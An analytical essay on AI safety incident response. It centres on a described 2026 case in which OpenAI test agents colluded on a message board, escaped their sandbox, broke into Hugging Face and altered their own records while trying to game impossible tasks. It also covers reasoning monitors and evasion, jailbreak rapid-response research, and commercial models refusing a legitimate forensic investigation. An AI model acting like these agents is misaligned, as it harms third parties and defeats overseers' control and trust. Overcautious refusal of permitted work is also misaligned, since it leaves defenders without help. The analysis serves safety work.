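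Delay did harm even on the last day. The alert came at 12:03 on July 19. At 14:43 the agents were reading 956 secrets from a protected store, and during the afternoon they took administrator control of a research cluster. If staff had followed OpenAI's current half-hour rule for the most serious alerts, the pause would have come at about 12:33, two hours before the agents read the secrets.

Full containment also took longer than the first stop order suggests. OpenAI had shut down all known work with the main model's family by July 23, but on July 29 it found one more version running. Staff could stop a run quickly once they found it, but took ten days to find every copy.

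OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) accepts that weak escalation contributed to the incident. The technical report published the same day says some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while the blog post says "should have". "Should have" fits the dates better, because by July 5 one team had seen the board, on-call staff had investigated it, and the agents had crashed a service, but nobody with authority to act had put these facts together.

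### How Hugging Face stopped an unknown attacker

Hugging Face corrected the problem much faster than OpenAI, even though it knew less. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company used AI to sort its security alerts, and related signals from several systems revealed the attack. Its staff closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials without knowing who the attacker was or which model it used. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged in its first public account that Hugging Face had stopped the activity before the two companies' teams made contact.

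This is good evidence for the practical case for resilience. Hugging Face could hardly have prepared for an accidental attack by another company's test agents, but general tools and trained staff worked against it. However, Hugging Face noted that the industry had been forecasting this broad type of attack, carried out by AI agents.

The response could still have been quicker. July 11 was a Saturday, and the agents spread through the company's systems over the weekend. Recorded Future, which sells threat intelligence, reports in its blog post *The Hugging Face Hack was Cheap Persistence at Work* that Hugging Face's tools had combined the signals but did not rate the result critical enough to wake the response team in time. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* also reports that the alert's severity was never raised as it should have been. The last recorded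 action came on Monday, July 13, after staff had cut the agents' network access.

AI attackers are hard to detect partly because they can make many small attempts. The security training organization SANS describes the early probes as weak signals that each fell below the threshold for escalation. If a system alerts staff only when a single event scores 10 for suspicion, thirty probes that score 3 each will not trigger an alert, although together they are far more alarming than one event that scores 10. Adding up the scores for related events fixes this, but thirty harmless oddities can then trigger an alert too.

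Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a severe signal pages a responder within minutes on any day of the week. This change costs little compared with building a new detection system, and it addresses the step that failed, which was getting a responder's attention quickly.

Staff then used AI to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events and work out what the attacker had done, which took hours instead of the usual days. But the commercial models they tried first refused, because the work involved submitting real attack commands and the models' safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open model it could run on its own machines.

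In this case, a safeguard against a named threat, AI-aided cyberattacks, hindered the response to a real cyberattack. Hugging Face advises defenders to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it, but doesn't conclude that developers should drop such safeguards. Developers can also give vetted defenders fuller access, as OpenAI did for Hugging Face after the incident. Either arrangement has to be in place before an attack, so a fast response depends on some foresight about what responders will need.

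The harm was limited. According to noze, Hugging Face confirmed access to five datasets containing solutions to cybersecurity challenges, and found that its customer-facing models and software packages were unaffected. The agents were trying to score well on a test, and attackers trying to destroy data or disable services could have done much more harm with the same access in two days and ten hours.

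### Would a better list of threats have helped?

Cyberattack was already a named threat at OpenAI, which designated a model as Critical in that area for the first time a few weeks later. Because the company had named the threat, it needed to measure its models against it, so it was running ExploitGym with safeguards turned off. The test therefore created some of the danger it was supposed to measure, and any developer that tests for dangerous abilities takes a similar risk.

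The list had no entry for what staff saw in May, when agents that were supposed to work separately began to cooperate. OpenAI concluded that such behavior does not always fit traditional categories of safety or security incidents, and that responding to it can require specialists from several teams. For example, a security engineer might regard messages between agents as a research oddity, while a researcher might assume that unauthorized internet access was the security team's job.

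By late May, a team had just watched this happen, so adding it to the list required no forecast. The break-in at Hugging Face was still 46 days away. The failure was therefore in not updating the list. Popper's argument about undiscovered knowledge is no excuse for that, and a longer list at the start of the year might not have prevented it.

The June 27 alert suggests that an entry alone would not have been enough. Scanning inside a network is a familiar warning sign, and the responders also found the message board, but they let the run continue, plausibly because it was a hacking test and hacking seemed normal. They needed a rule for what to do, such as "if agents in separate runs exchange messages, stop the runs until someone understands why", which is an if-then commitment triggered by an observed event instead of a test score.

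OpenAI is now writing rules of this kind. Its new protocol will set severity levels for behaviors such as unauthorized coordination between agents and attempts to get around restrictions. It will also specify which teams must respond and who can pause work, isolate systems or approve a restart. This program to speed up error correction has therefore added to the list of named threats, in this case for incident responders to use.

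Better threat modeling could also have addressed the agents' motive. ExploitGym had 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and the test's creators had warned that some tasks might be impossible. The unsolved tasks made up 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board. Researchers had known for a decade that AI systems cheat when cheating earns a reward, and OpenAI had trained the main model to be unusually persistent. Someone who connected these facts might have guessed that persistent agents with impossible tasks would look for ways to cheat, and could have removed the tasks or let the agents give up. But this reasoning is much easier in hindsight.

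General-purpose protections might have prevented the incident without anyone describing this scenario in advance. In a test designed afterward, OpenAI found that agents were more than 100 times less likely to compromise its infrastructure when they had the instructions and software that models have in ordinary ChatGPT use. OpenAI had left these protections out because it wanted to measure the models' highest ability and assumed that the isolation would hold.

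### The monitor that might have caught it

OpenAI already monitored the written reasoning of many of its models, but not in these tests. Its staff had focused on coding agents used inside the company and on major training runs, which they considered the riskiest work. The new system covers all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. For Astra, it covers all tool use.

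OpenAI built the system in stages to limit its cost. Simple detectors examine the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything that looks suspicious to more expensive AI investigators, which read the model's reasoning and check the whole sequence of actions. At an overhead of roughly 20%, a company spending $10 million running models in covered tests would spend about $2 million more monitoring them.

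OpenAI's two half-hour limits and 35-second shutdown should let staff stop a model about an hour after the system first flags a grave problem. At Hugging Face, the agents took just under 13 hours to go from running commands on one machine to having administrator-level access across several clusters. A one-hour response would have been fast enough there if the alert had come early. OpenAI is also working on automatic shutdowns for when staff don't answer.

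OpenAI estimates that this system would have detected the agents' first relevant activity and paged its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. If so, the page would have arrived by the early hours of July 10, giving staff far more time than they needed to stop the tests.

This is a retrospective estimate, and there are several reasons to discount it:

- OpenAI knew what it was looking for. Its investigators had improved their monitors' ability to find the behaviors involved in this incident, using what they had learned from it. The next incident may involve different ones.
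- The estimate concerns when staff would have received a page, not when they would have acted. On June 27 staff received an alert, understood much of it and let the run continue. The new rule about pausing may matter more than the new monitor.
- OpenAI gives no false-alarm rate alongside the estimate. A monitor that flags almost everything would also have flagged this attack.

An example with invented numbers shows why false alarms matter. Suppose a test involves 20,000 agents, and the monitor wrongly pages staff for one in every 200. If each of the 100 false alarms takes half an hour to dismiss, staff spend 50 hours on them. If staff can't dismiss ten of them in time, they have to pause the work ten times unnecessarily. These pauses would create the pressure Mengesha warned about to relax standards.

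The incident was also easy to detect in one respect, because the agents stated their intentions openly in their reasoning and their activity crashed a service. They tried to fool the software that graded the test, but OpenAI found little evidence that they tried to hide from human reviewers. A monitor that reads reasoning should do well against agents like these, but might do worse against a model that was trying to avoid human attention.

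### What the independent reviewers checked

OpenAI let outsiders examine the agents' behavior. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports what two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, did over six days at the company's offices. The reviewers took no payment from OpenAI for the assessment. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but the reviewers state that they noted every important removal.

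About 1,200 agents communicated on the second message board between July 8 and July 13, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. More than 50 agents found the board within a few hours of the first message. Roughly 700 of the 1,200 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Of the 533 agents active on the board once the attack was under way, over 90% quickly took part.

A late decision can do a lot of harm when agents share what they learn. If staff had stopped the tests on the evening of July 8, they would have faced a few dozen agents that were mostly asking one another for help. By July 11, hundreds of agents were attacking another company. While staff wait for stronger evidence, the problem may grow much faster than their understanding of it.

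The review doesn't confirm OpenAI's estimate about the monitor. It did not cover the effectiveness of safeguards, OpenAI's investigation and planned remedies, or the warning signs in May. OpenAI asked the security company CrowdStrike to help validate its key findings, but nobody outside OpenAI has published a test of whether the new monitor would have paged staff a day early. An outside team could test this by running the monitor on records of several incidents it had not seen, mixed with many harmless runs, and counting the incidents it caught and the false alarms.

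Error correction may also be limited by its reliance on AI. The reviewers had so much material that they depended on AI agents to read most of it, using about $400,000 in computing credits from OpenAI. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and made mistakes that the reviewers sometimes took a long time to catch. Wijk and colleagues couldn't rule out that some of the analysis was deliberately misleading. They also found that some of the attacking agents had altered small parts of their own records. People investigating thousands of fast-moving agents may have to use AI, and the reliability of their corrections then depends on that AI.

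### Finding flaws faster than fixing them

Software security has a longer record of error correction, and AI has recently changed the field by making flaws much easier to find. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws its models have found in other people's software. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, November 2026) reports a critical review of the ledger by the security firm VulnCheck, which counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. Only about 4% of the total were marked as fixed.

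The count may understate progress, since some maintainers may have fixed flaws that the ledger doesn't yet show as fixed, and others may have received their reports only recently. It also weights trivial and grave flaws equally. Even so, the gap is very large, because a model can search thousands of programs at once, while each flaw it reports needs somebody to confirm that it is real, write a fix that doesn't break anything else, test it and release it. Users then have to install the fix. Many maintainers are volunteers working in their spare time.

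If maintainers receive f reports a week and fix r of them, the backlog after w weeks is

backlog = (f − r) × w

If maintainers receive reports of 20 flaws a week and fix five, 150 flaws are waiting after ten weeks. If a better model doubles the reports to 40 a week and the maintainers still fix five, the backlog after ten weeks is 350. In that case, spending more on detection lengthens the list of known flaws without fixing any more of them. It may also increase the danger if attackers obtain the list or use similar models to find the same flaws.

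The bottleneck in error correction varies between organizations. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 security flaws in October 2026 alone, more than in any earlier full year (Krebs on Security, *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*, October 2026). A wealthy company with its own engineers can evidently speed up its fixes when AI finds more flaws, but a volunteer project may be unable to. Funding for error correction would probably do more good if it paid for maintainers and for AI tools that write and test fixes than if it paid for another search for flaws.

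Maintainers don't need to fix every flaw at once. Attackers have exploited only about 1.4% of recorded flaws, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026). If that share held for the 4,866 flaws in Anthropic's ledger, attackers would exploit about 68 of them. Guessing which 68 requires threat modeling, which means thinking about who might attack, what they would want and which flaws would help them. Threat modeling becomes more valuable as the backlog grows.

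OpenAI had a similar problem in July. Its engineers fixed the flaw they had found in the internal service and reported it to the software's developer on July 6. Two days later the agents were getting out in other ways. Each fix was correct, but the agents found new flaws faster than staff could fix the old ones. Reducing what the agents could reach would have helped more than a quick repair, and OpenAI eventually removed the service from that research environment.

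### Rapid response to jailbreaks

Researchers have tested rapid response in controlled experiments on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer requests it should refuse. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, November 2024) proposed that developers watch for new jailbreaks and block each type soon after it appears, instead of trying to build an unbreakable defense.

The team built a benchmark to measure how well this works. They gave a defense a few examples of a jailbreaking strategy and had a language model write many similar prompts, a step the paper calls proliferation. The defense adapted to the enlarged set, and the team then tested it against new attacks that used the same strategy and against variations it had not seen. Of the five ways of adapting they compared, retraining a classifier that screens prompts before they reach the model worked best.

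Given only one example of each attack strategy, this defense cut the success rate of attacks of the same kind by a factor of more than 240, and that of unfamiliar variations by a factor of more than 15. If 24% of attempts had succeeded before, fewer than 0.1% of the familiar attacks and fewer than 1.6% of the variations would have succeeded afterwards.

These results are impressive, but they cover only the last parts of correction time, because the researchers gave the defense its examples. A real developer has to notice that a jailbreak has worked, possibly among millions of conversations, and a user who has obtained dangerous instructions has no reason to report it. The first attempts also still succeed under this approach. That may be tolerable if the result is a rude poem or even a fraudulent email, but much less so if it is a usable recipe for a pathogen.

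Anthropic's later work combined rapid response with preparation. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, early 2025) describes classifiers that screen conversations for particular kinds of dangerous content. The team wrote down what the model may and may not discuss, then used AI to generate training examples before any real attack. Paid testers spent an estimated 3,000 hours attacking a prototype without finding a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly all the forbidden questions. In a public test of a newer version that February, four participants got past all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

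When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it used classifiers of this type to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It also paid outsiders to find jailbreaks and planned to retrain the classifiers on synthetic versions of any they found. Because the company had named the threat, it knew what to block, and it used rapid response to deal with the gaps. In an internal search completed in October 2026, Anthropic's staff looked for successful jailbreaks even earlier, instead of waiting for users to make them.

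### When models get better at avoiding detection

Newer AI models are sometimes better than older ones at evading the systems that monitor them. A developer that relies on detection therefore has to test its monitor again on each new model, because the success rate it measured on older models may not hold.

Adding a second monitor helps if the two fail for different reasons. If one monitor misses 10% of dangerous actions and another misses 20%, both will miss

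0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02

or 2% of them, provided that their failures are independent. If both depend on the model's written reasoning, a model that learns to leave its plans out of that reasoning may get past both, and the true figure could be close to 10%. OpenAI draws a similar lesson from the incident, and now plans overlapping controls that include network sensors and decoys as well as monitors that read reasoning.

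Better evasion would mainly delay detection, the first stage of correction. A half-hour rule and a 35-second shutdown can't help if nobody receives an alert. Developers can partly compensate by limiting what a model could do undetected, for example by keeping it off the internet or giving it only the credentials its task requires. They can also have a model try to get past the monitors, and delay its wider use if it succeeds too often. That would require a developer to set a threshold for detection reliability before it knew what the next model could do.

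## When fast response can replace foresight, and when it cannot

A developer that can't be sure its monitors will catch problems with its next model has to decide how much to rely on correcting harms rather than preventing them. The answer depends largely on how damage grows before anyone contains it, which a small formula can illustrate. Its values are hypothetical because nobody has measured the real ones.

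### A formula for expected loss

Let q be the share of harmful events that fall under a named threat, and a the fraction of those that prevention stops. Let L be the correction time and D(L) the damage an event has done by then. Prevention stops a share q × a of all events, so

expected loss per event = (1 − qa) × D(L)

Suppose a list covers 70% of harmful events (q = 0.7) and safeguards stop 80% of those (a = 0.8). The expected loss is then 0.44 D. Of this, 0.14 D comes from listed events that get past the safeguards and 0.30 D from unlisted events.

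The developer could perfect its safeguards against named threats, or it could shorten its correction time by T, the time in which damage doubles.

| Improvement | Loss if damage doubles every T days | Loss if damage is complete at once |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.44 D | 0.44 D |
| Perfect prevention of named threats | 0.30 D | 0.30 D |
| Correction time shorter by T | 0.22 D | 0.44 D |
| Both | 0.15 D | 0.30 D |

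When damage keeps doubling, faster correction does better than prevention because it also halves the harm from events that nobody listed. Cutting response time by about 0.55 T would match perfect prevention, which no real safeguard achieves. Faster correction does not help when all the damage happens at once, as when poisoned water kills people before any alarm sounds.

Each improvement also makes the other less valuable. Shortening the correction time saves 0.22 D with the existing safeguards but only 0.15 D once prevention is perfect, because fewer events remain to correct.

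Speed loses its advantage if the list is nearly complete. With safeguards that stop 80% of listed events, perfect prevention beats a cut of T once the list covers more than about 83% of events. It matters even more whether the worst harms are on the list. If a listed event does ten times as much damage as an unlisted one, the expected loss, measured in units of an unlisted event's damage, is

0.14 × 10 + 0.30 × 1 = 1.70

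Halving all damage reduces the loss to 0.85, and perfect prevention reduces it to 0.30. If the unlisted events do ten times the damage instead, the loss starts at 3.14. Halving the damage then reduces it to 1.57, while perfect prevention reduces it only to 3.00. Supporters of threat lists and critical rationalists could therefore agree on the formula and still disagree about the budget.

### The longest tolerable correction time

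Some harms have a point after which people can't recover, and a response has to arrive before it. If damage starts at D₀ and doubles every T days, then after L days it is

D(L) = D₀ × 2^(L/T)

Setting this equal to D\*, the point of no recovery, gives the longest tolerable correction time:

L\* = T × log₂(D\* / D₀)

Suppose ten people carry a new virus at the start, and health officials lose the ability to trace contacts once 10,000 people have it. Cases must grow 1,000-fold to reach that point, which takes about ten doublings. If cases double every three days, officials have about 30 days to respond. An intruder who starts with one computer and doubles that number every six hours reaches 1,000 in about two and a half days.

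Slowing the growth gives officials far more time than starting with fewer infected people. If travel limits lengthened the virus's doubling time from three days to six, officials would have 60 days instead of 30. If the outbreak began with one infected person instead of ten but still doubled every three days, they would gain only ten days.

### Four harms and what people can undo

| Harm | What people can undo | What they can't undo | When speed helps |
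|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak of a model on the developer's servers | The flaw, by blocking the technique or withdrawing the model | The spread of answers that users have already copied | When no single answer does great harm |
| Network intrusion | Stolen access and damaged machines, if backups survive | The theft of data | When staff can act within minutes or hours |
| Stolen or openly released model weights | Very little | The existence of copies outside the developer's control | Before the copying finishes |
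| Engineered pathogen | Further spread, at great cost | Deaths | When the outbreak starts small and doctors recognize it early |

A jailbreak is the easiest of these to correct. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a case from June 2026. Three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the US government imposed export controls because it had learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed the model's safeguards and used it to find software vulnerabilities. The controls barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and its less restricted version, Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. It restored Fable 5 after 19 days with a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests.

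Anthropic's tests found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities. If those results are right, the suspension prevented little harm but deprived every customer of the model. A fast shutdown is therefore most useful to people who can also judge quickly how serious a problem is. Anthropic has since drafted a five-level severity scale for jailbreaks, and the lack of a near-term fix is one reason to raise a rating.

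Peng and colleagues, who tested rapid response to jailbreaks, recommend it with similar limits. They think it works best when each failure does little damage, or when an attacker needs a long series of exchanges with the model. It may be inadequate on its own if one answer can directly cause substantial harm.

Network intrusions leave much less time. CrowdStrike (2026), a security company, found that criminals in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to move from the first system they entered to others. The fastest took 27 seconds, and in another case data theft began within four minutes. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that in investigations by Google's Mandiant, the median intruder had been inside for 14 days before discovery, and 122 days in espionage cases. Both companies sell security services and see only some intrusions, but the gap between minutes and days is too wide for that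 to explain. Even an organization that stopped every intruder an hour after entry would act about half an hour after the average criminal had reached other systems.

Hugging Face recovered from an intrusion that lasted more than two days, though its attackers weren't trying to destroy anything. Andrew Rubin, a security executive quoted in Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot*, therefore goes too far as a general rule when he concludes that organizations no longer have time to respond "before the damage is done". Recovery depends heavily on what the attackers leave intact. Kutscher finds that ransomware groups now deliberately destroy backups and the systems needed to restore them, so victims must pay or rebuild. A company can keep the damage reversible by storing backups where an intruder who controls its main network can't alter them. To do this, it only needs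 to foresee that some attacker will target the backups.

### Copies that nobody can recall

Fast response cannot replace foresight once a developer publishes a model's weights, because nobody can correct every copy. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) contrast two OpenAI releases in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. OpenAI restored the previous version of GPT-4o after outside evaluators found that an April 2025 update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not do the same for gpt-oss-120b, an open model that people download more than three million times a month. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that developers can't guarantee that users of open models will install later fixes.

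Releasing a model's weights also makes misuse harder to detect. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that developers can't observe how people use the released weights or trace misuse to its source. Anyone who makes a harmful version can share it, so many attackers may use one person's work.

Developers lose the chance to correct mistakes after an open release, which makes safeguards before release more valuable, as *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) argues. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI found that it scored only 1.2 percentage points below its frontier closed model on a test of practical biological knowledge and troubleshooting. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data is one safeguard that can last after release. Casper and colleagues report that this has significantly reduced some models' knowledge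 of biological risks, and that one filtering method used less than 1% of the computing power spent on training. Another attempt, on gpt-oss, was ineffective. Filtering also protects only against subjects that the developer thought to remove, so open release makes foresight more important.

Stolen weights differ because the thief may keep them secret, which leaves the developer unaware of the loss but also limits the number of copies. A fast response can still help while the theft is under way. Anthropic restricts how quickly data can leave its systems. With a limit of ten gigabytes a day, a thief would need 100 days to take a one-terabyte model file, and staff would have that long to notice. Anthropic also found that setting up the limits improved its detection and response, because staff had to learn how data normally flowed out.

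A rival can copy some of a model's abilities without stealing the file, by sending the model huge numbers of questions and training its own model on the answers. This technique is called distillation. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that US agencies accused six China-based companies of doing this to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. A developer can close the accounts involved, but the rival keeps the model it trained.

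### An outbreak that doubles every three days

The early spread of COVID-19 gives a rough idea of how much time an engineered pathogen might leave to respond, though an attacker could choose something faster, slower or deadlier. Sanche, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *High Contagiousness and Rapid Spread of Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome Coronavirus 2*, estimated that infections in Wuhan at first doubled every 2.3 to 3.3 days, whereas earlier estimates had put the doubling time at six to seven days. Officials who trusted the earlier estimates would have expected a thousandfold increase to take 60 to 70 days, rather than the 23 to 33 days implied by the later ones.

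Doubling time comes from the growth rate r, since

T = ln 2 / r

as *Doubling Time of the COVID-19 Epidemic by Province, China* explains. It stays constant only while r does, and officials have to estimate r from the cases they know about. *Novel coronavirus 2019-nCoV (COVID-19)* estimated that doctors identified only about 5% of infections in Wuhan between January 1 and 22, 2020, because a new disease is hard to recognize. The true number was therefore about 20 times the confirmed one. With a three-day doubling time, an outbreak takes about 13 days to grow twentyfold, so officials who judged its size from confirmed cases would have been 13 days behind.

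Nor is there a switch that ends an epidemic. To make an outbreak shrink, people must prevent a share of transmission equal to

1 − 1 / R₀

where R₀ is the average number of people each case infects when nobody is immune. The Wuhan study put this share at 58% to 76%. Sanche and colleagues' higher estimate of R₀, 5.7, implies about 82%. Few governments could achieve that quickly without measures they had prepared beforehand.

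An attacker could also shorten the available time by releasing a pathogen in several places. Ten equal outbreaks would start 3.3 doublings ahead of a single one, which would remove about ten of the 30 days.

Prevention has an advantage against biological attacks because attackers need time to prepare. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) finds that developers' biological thresholds share a focus on help for people with little scientific training. The Forum cautions that information alone may not be enough, since attackers still need laboratories and dangerous materials. Officials who have named this threat can look for suspicious purchases weeks or months before anyone falls ill.

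They still need a plan for failure. Mengesha doubts that even 99% reliable prevention would guarantee containment. If 100 groups attempted an attack and each had a 1% chance of getting through, the probability that at least one succeeded would be

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

The groups' chances might not be independent, and there may be far fewer than 100 groups. But even with excellent prevention, a government still needs vaccines, protective equipment and disease monitoring.

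### How lists and alarms change each other

The loss formula treats prevention and correction as separate, but naming a threat can also shorten the response to it. A developer that counts only the attacks its list prevents will therefore undervalue the list. For example, if rehearsing listed events lets staff recognize them one doubling time sooner, the damage from those that get past the safeguards falls from 0.14 D to 0.07 D, and the total falls from 0.44 D to 0.37 D.

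Monitoring can improve the list in turn. If an alarm reveals a new kind of harm and the developer builds equally good safeguards against it, the list might cover 80% of events instead of 70%, and the expected loss would fall from 0.44 D to 0.36 D. Mengesha's proposed registry of emergencies would work this way, with drills and real incidents adding scenarios. This kind of learning is only possible if people survive an early case and can investigate it.

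Events that disable detection are a bigger problem for the case for fast response. CrowdStrike describes criminals who used AI-generated scripts to erase forensic evidence. Kutscher reports that some spies hid for nearly 400 days on network devices that security software doesn't cover. Many organizations keep logs for only 90 days, so by the time they found the spies, the records of how the break-in happened were gone.

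To see the effect, suppose 5% of events disable the alarms and do 50 times the usual damage before anyone notices. Average damage per event is then

0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 50 = 3.45

times the usual amount. Halving the damage from ordinary events, by responding one doubling time sooner, now lowers the average by only 14%. Protecting the alarms so that just 1% of events disable them lowers it by 57%. A developer in this position should keep separate logs and monitors out of an attacker's reach before it pays for a faster shutdown. It should also name attacks on monitoring as a threat, since every other correction depends on that one.

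### Prevention without a list

Some preventive measures don't require anyone to say which harm they expect. If such a measure stops a fraction g of all events, the expected loss becomes

(1 − g) × (1 − qa) × D(L)

Given the earlier numbers, a general measure that stopped about 32% of events would do as much good as preventing every event from a named threat. Unlike faster correction, it would also work when the damage happens all at once.

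Access limits are the most familiar example. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted partners while restricting the public version. Casper and colleagues recommend staged release for open models. The developer first offers partial access and watches for unexpected uses, while it can still change its plans before publishing the weights. Limiting what an AI agent can access also helps, whether a criminal misuses the agent or the agent itself goes wrong.

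These measures still require some judgment about danger, because somebody must decide which users to trust and which connections an agent needs. They also burden everyone, including people who would have used the model well. The 19-day suspension of Fable 5, an extreme access limit, shut out defenders along with attackers.

Slower scaling is a broader form of general prevention. *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes an open letter that called for controls on the pace of AI development. Such controls would help by giving responders time to catch up. Suppose an organization can tolerate taking 30 days to correct an error and currently takes 20. Each year, attackers' better AI halves the tolerable time, while training and better tools cut the organization's correction time by a quarter. After one year, both times are 15 days. After two, the organization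 needs about 11 days but has only 7.5.

If AI progress ran at half that speed and the organization kept improving as before, the organization would stay within its limit for almost seven years. But if slower AI progress also halved the organization's rate of improvement, it would reach the limit after two years instead of one, so slowing down would only delay the same outcome. Deutsch's objection that slowing research weakens defenses is therefore strong where defenders depend on more capable AI, but weaker where they depend on hiring people, passing laws, running drills or fitting manual controls at water plants.

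Slower scaling also restrains only the developers that take part, and one outside the agreement could still release its weights.

### Is irreversibility a forecast?

Critical rationalists can object that calling a harm irreversible means predicting that nobody will learn how to remedy it, and Popper thought nobody could predict future knowledge. On this view, OpenAI's test for harms with no feasible remedy depends on the same kind of prophecy as the threat lists the critics reject.

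A safety policy needs to claim only that nobody will undo a harm within the tolerable correction time. The objection works against the broader claim that nobody will ever undo it. If officials have 30 days to contain a virus, a vaccine invented the following year won't contain the first outbreak, though it may be useful later. Officials can ask whether a remedy exists now and whether manufacturers could distribute it within a month.

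Some claims of irreversibility also have very good explanations. Doctors can't revive the victims of an epidemic, and a developer can't delete a file from a computer it has no access to. There is much less agreement on how AI might make a society's values or institutions permanent, so such a claim deserves more criticism before anyone commits a large budget to it.

Critics are right that people could abuse the word "irreversible". Almost any technology might do some permanent harm, and a rule against every such risk would also block research into remedies. A developer can avoid this by estimating how likely the harm is and how much of it people could repair. A $10 million safeguard that would prevent a $1 billion loss is worth buying if the chance of that loss exceeds 1%. If people could cheaply repair 90% of the damage afterwards, the chance would have to exceed 10%.

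Organizations can test many claims about reversibility before anything goes wrong. A water company can switch off its AI system for a day, run the plant by hand and time how long staff take to restore everything from backups. A developer can order staff to shut down every running copy of a model and see whether they find them all, which took OpenAI ten days in July. If the drill takes longer than the tolerable correction time, the organization should treat the harm as irreversible for now and put prevention first, then repeat the drill after improving its response.
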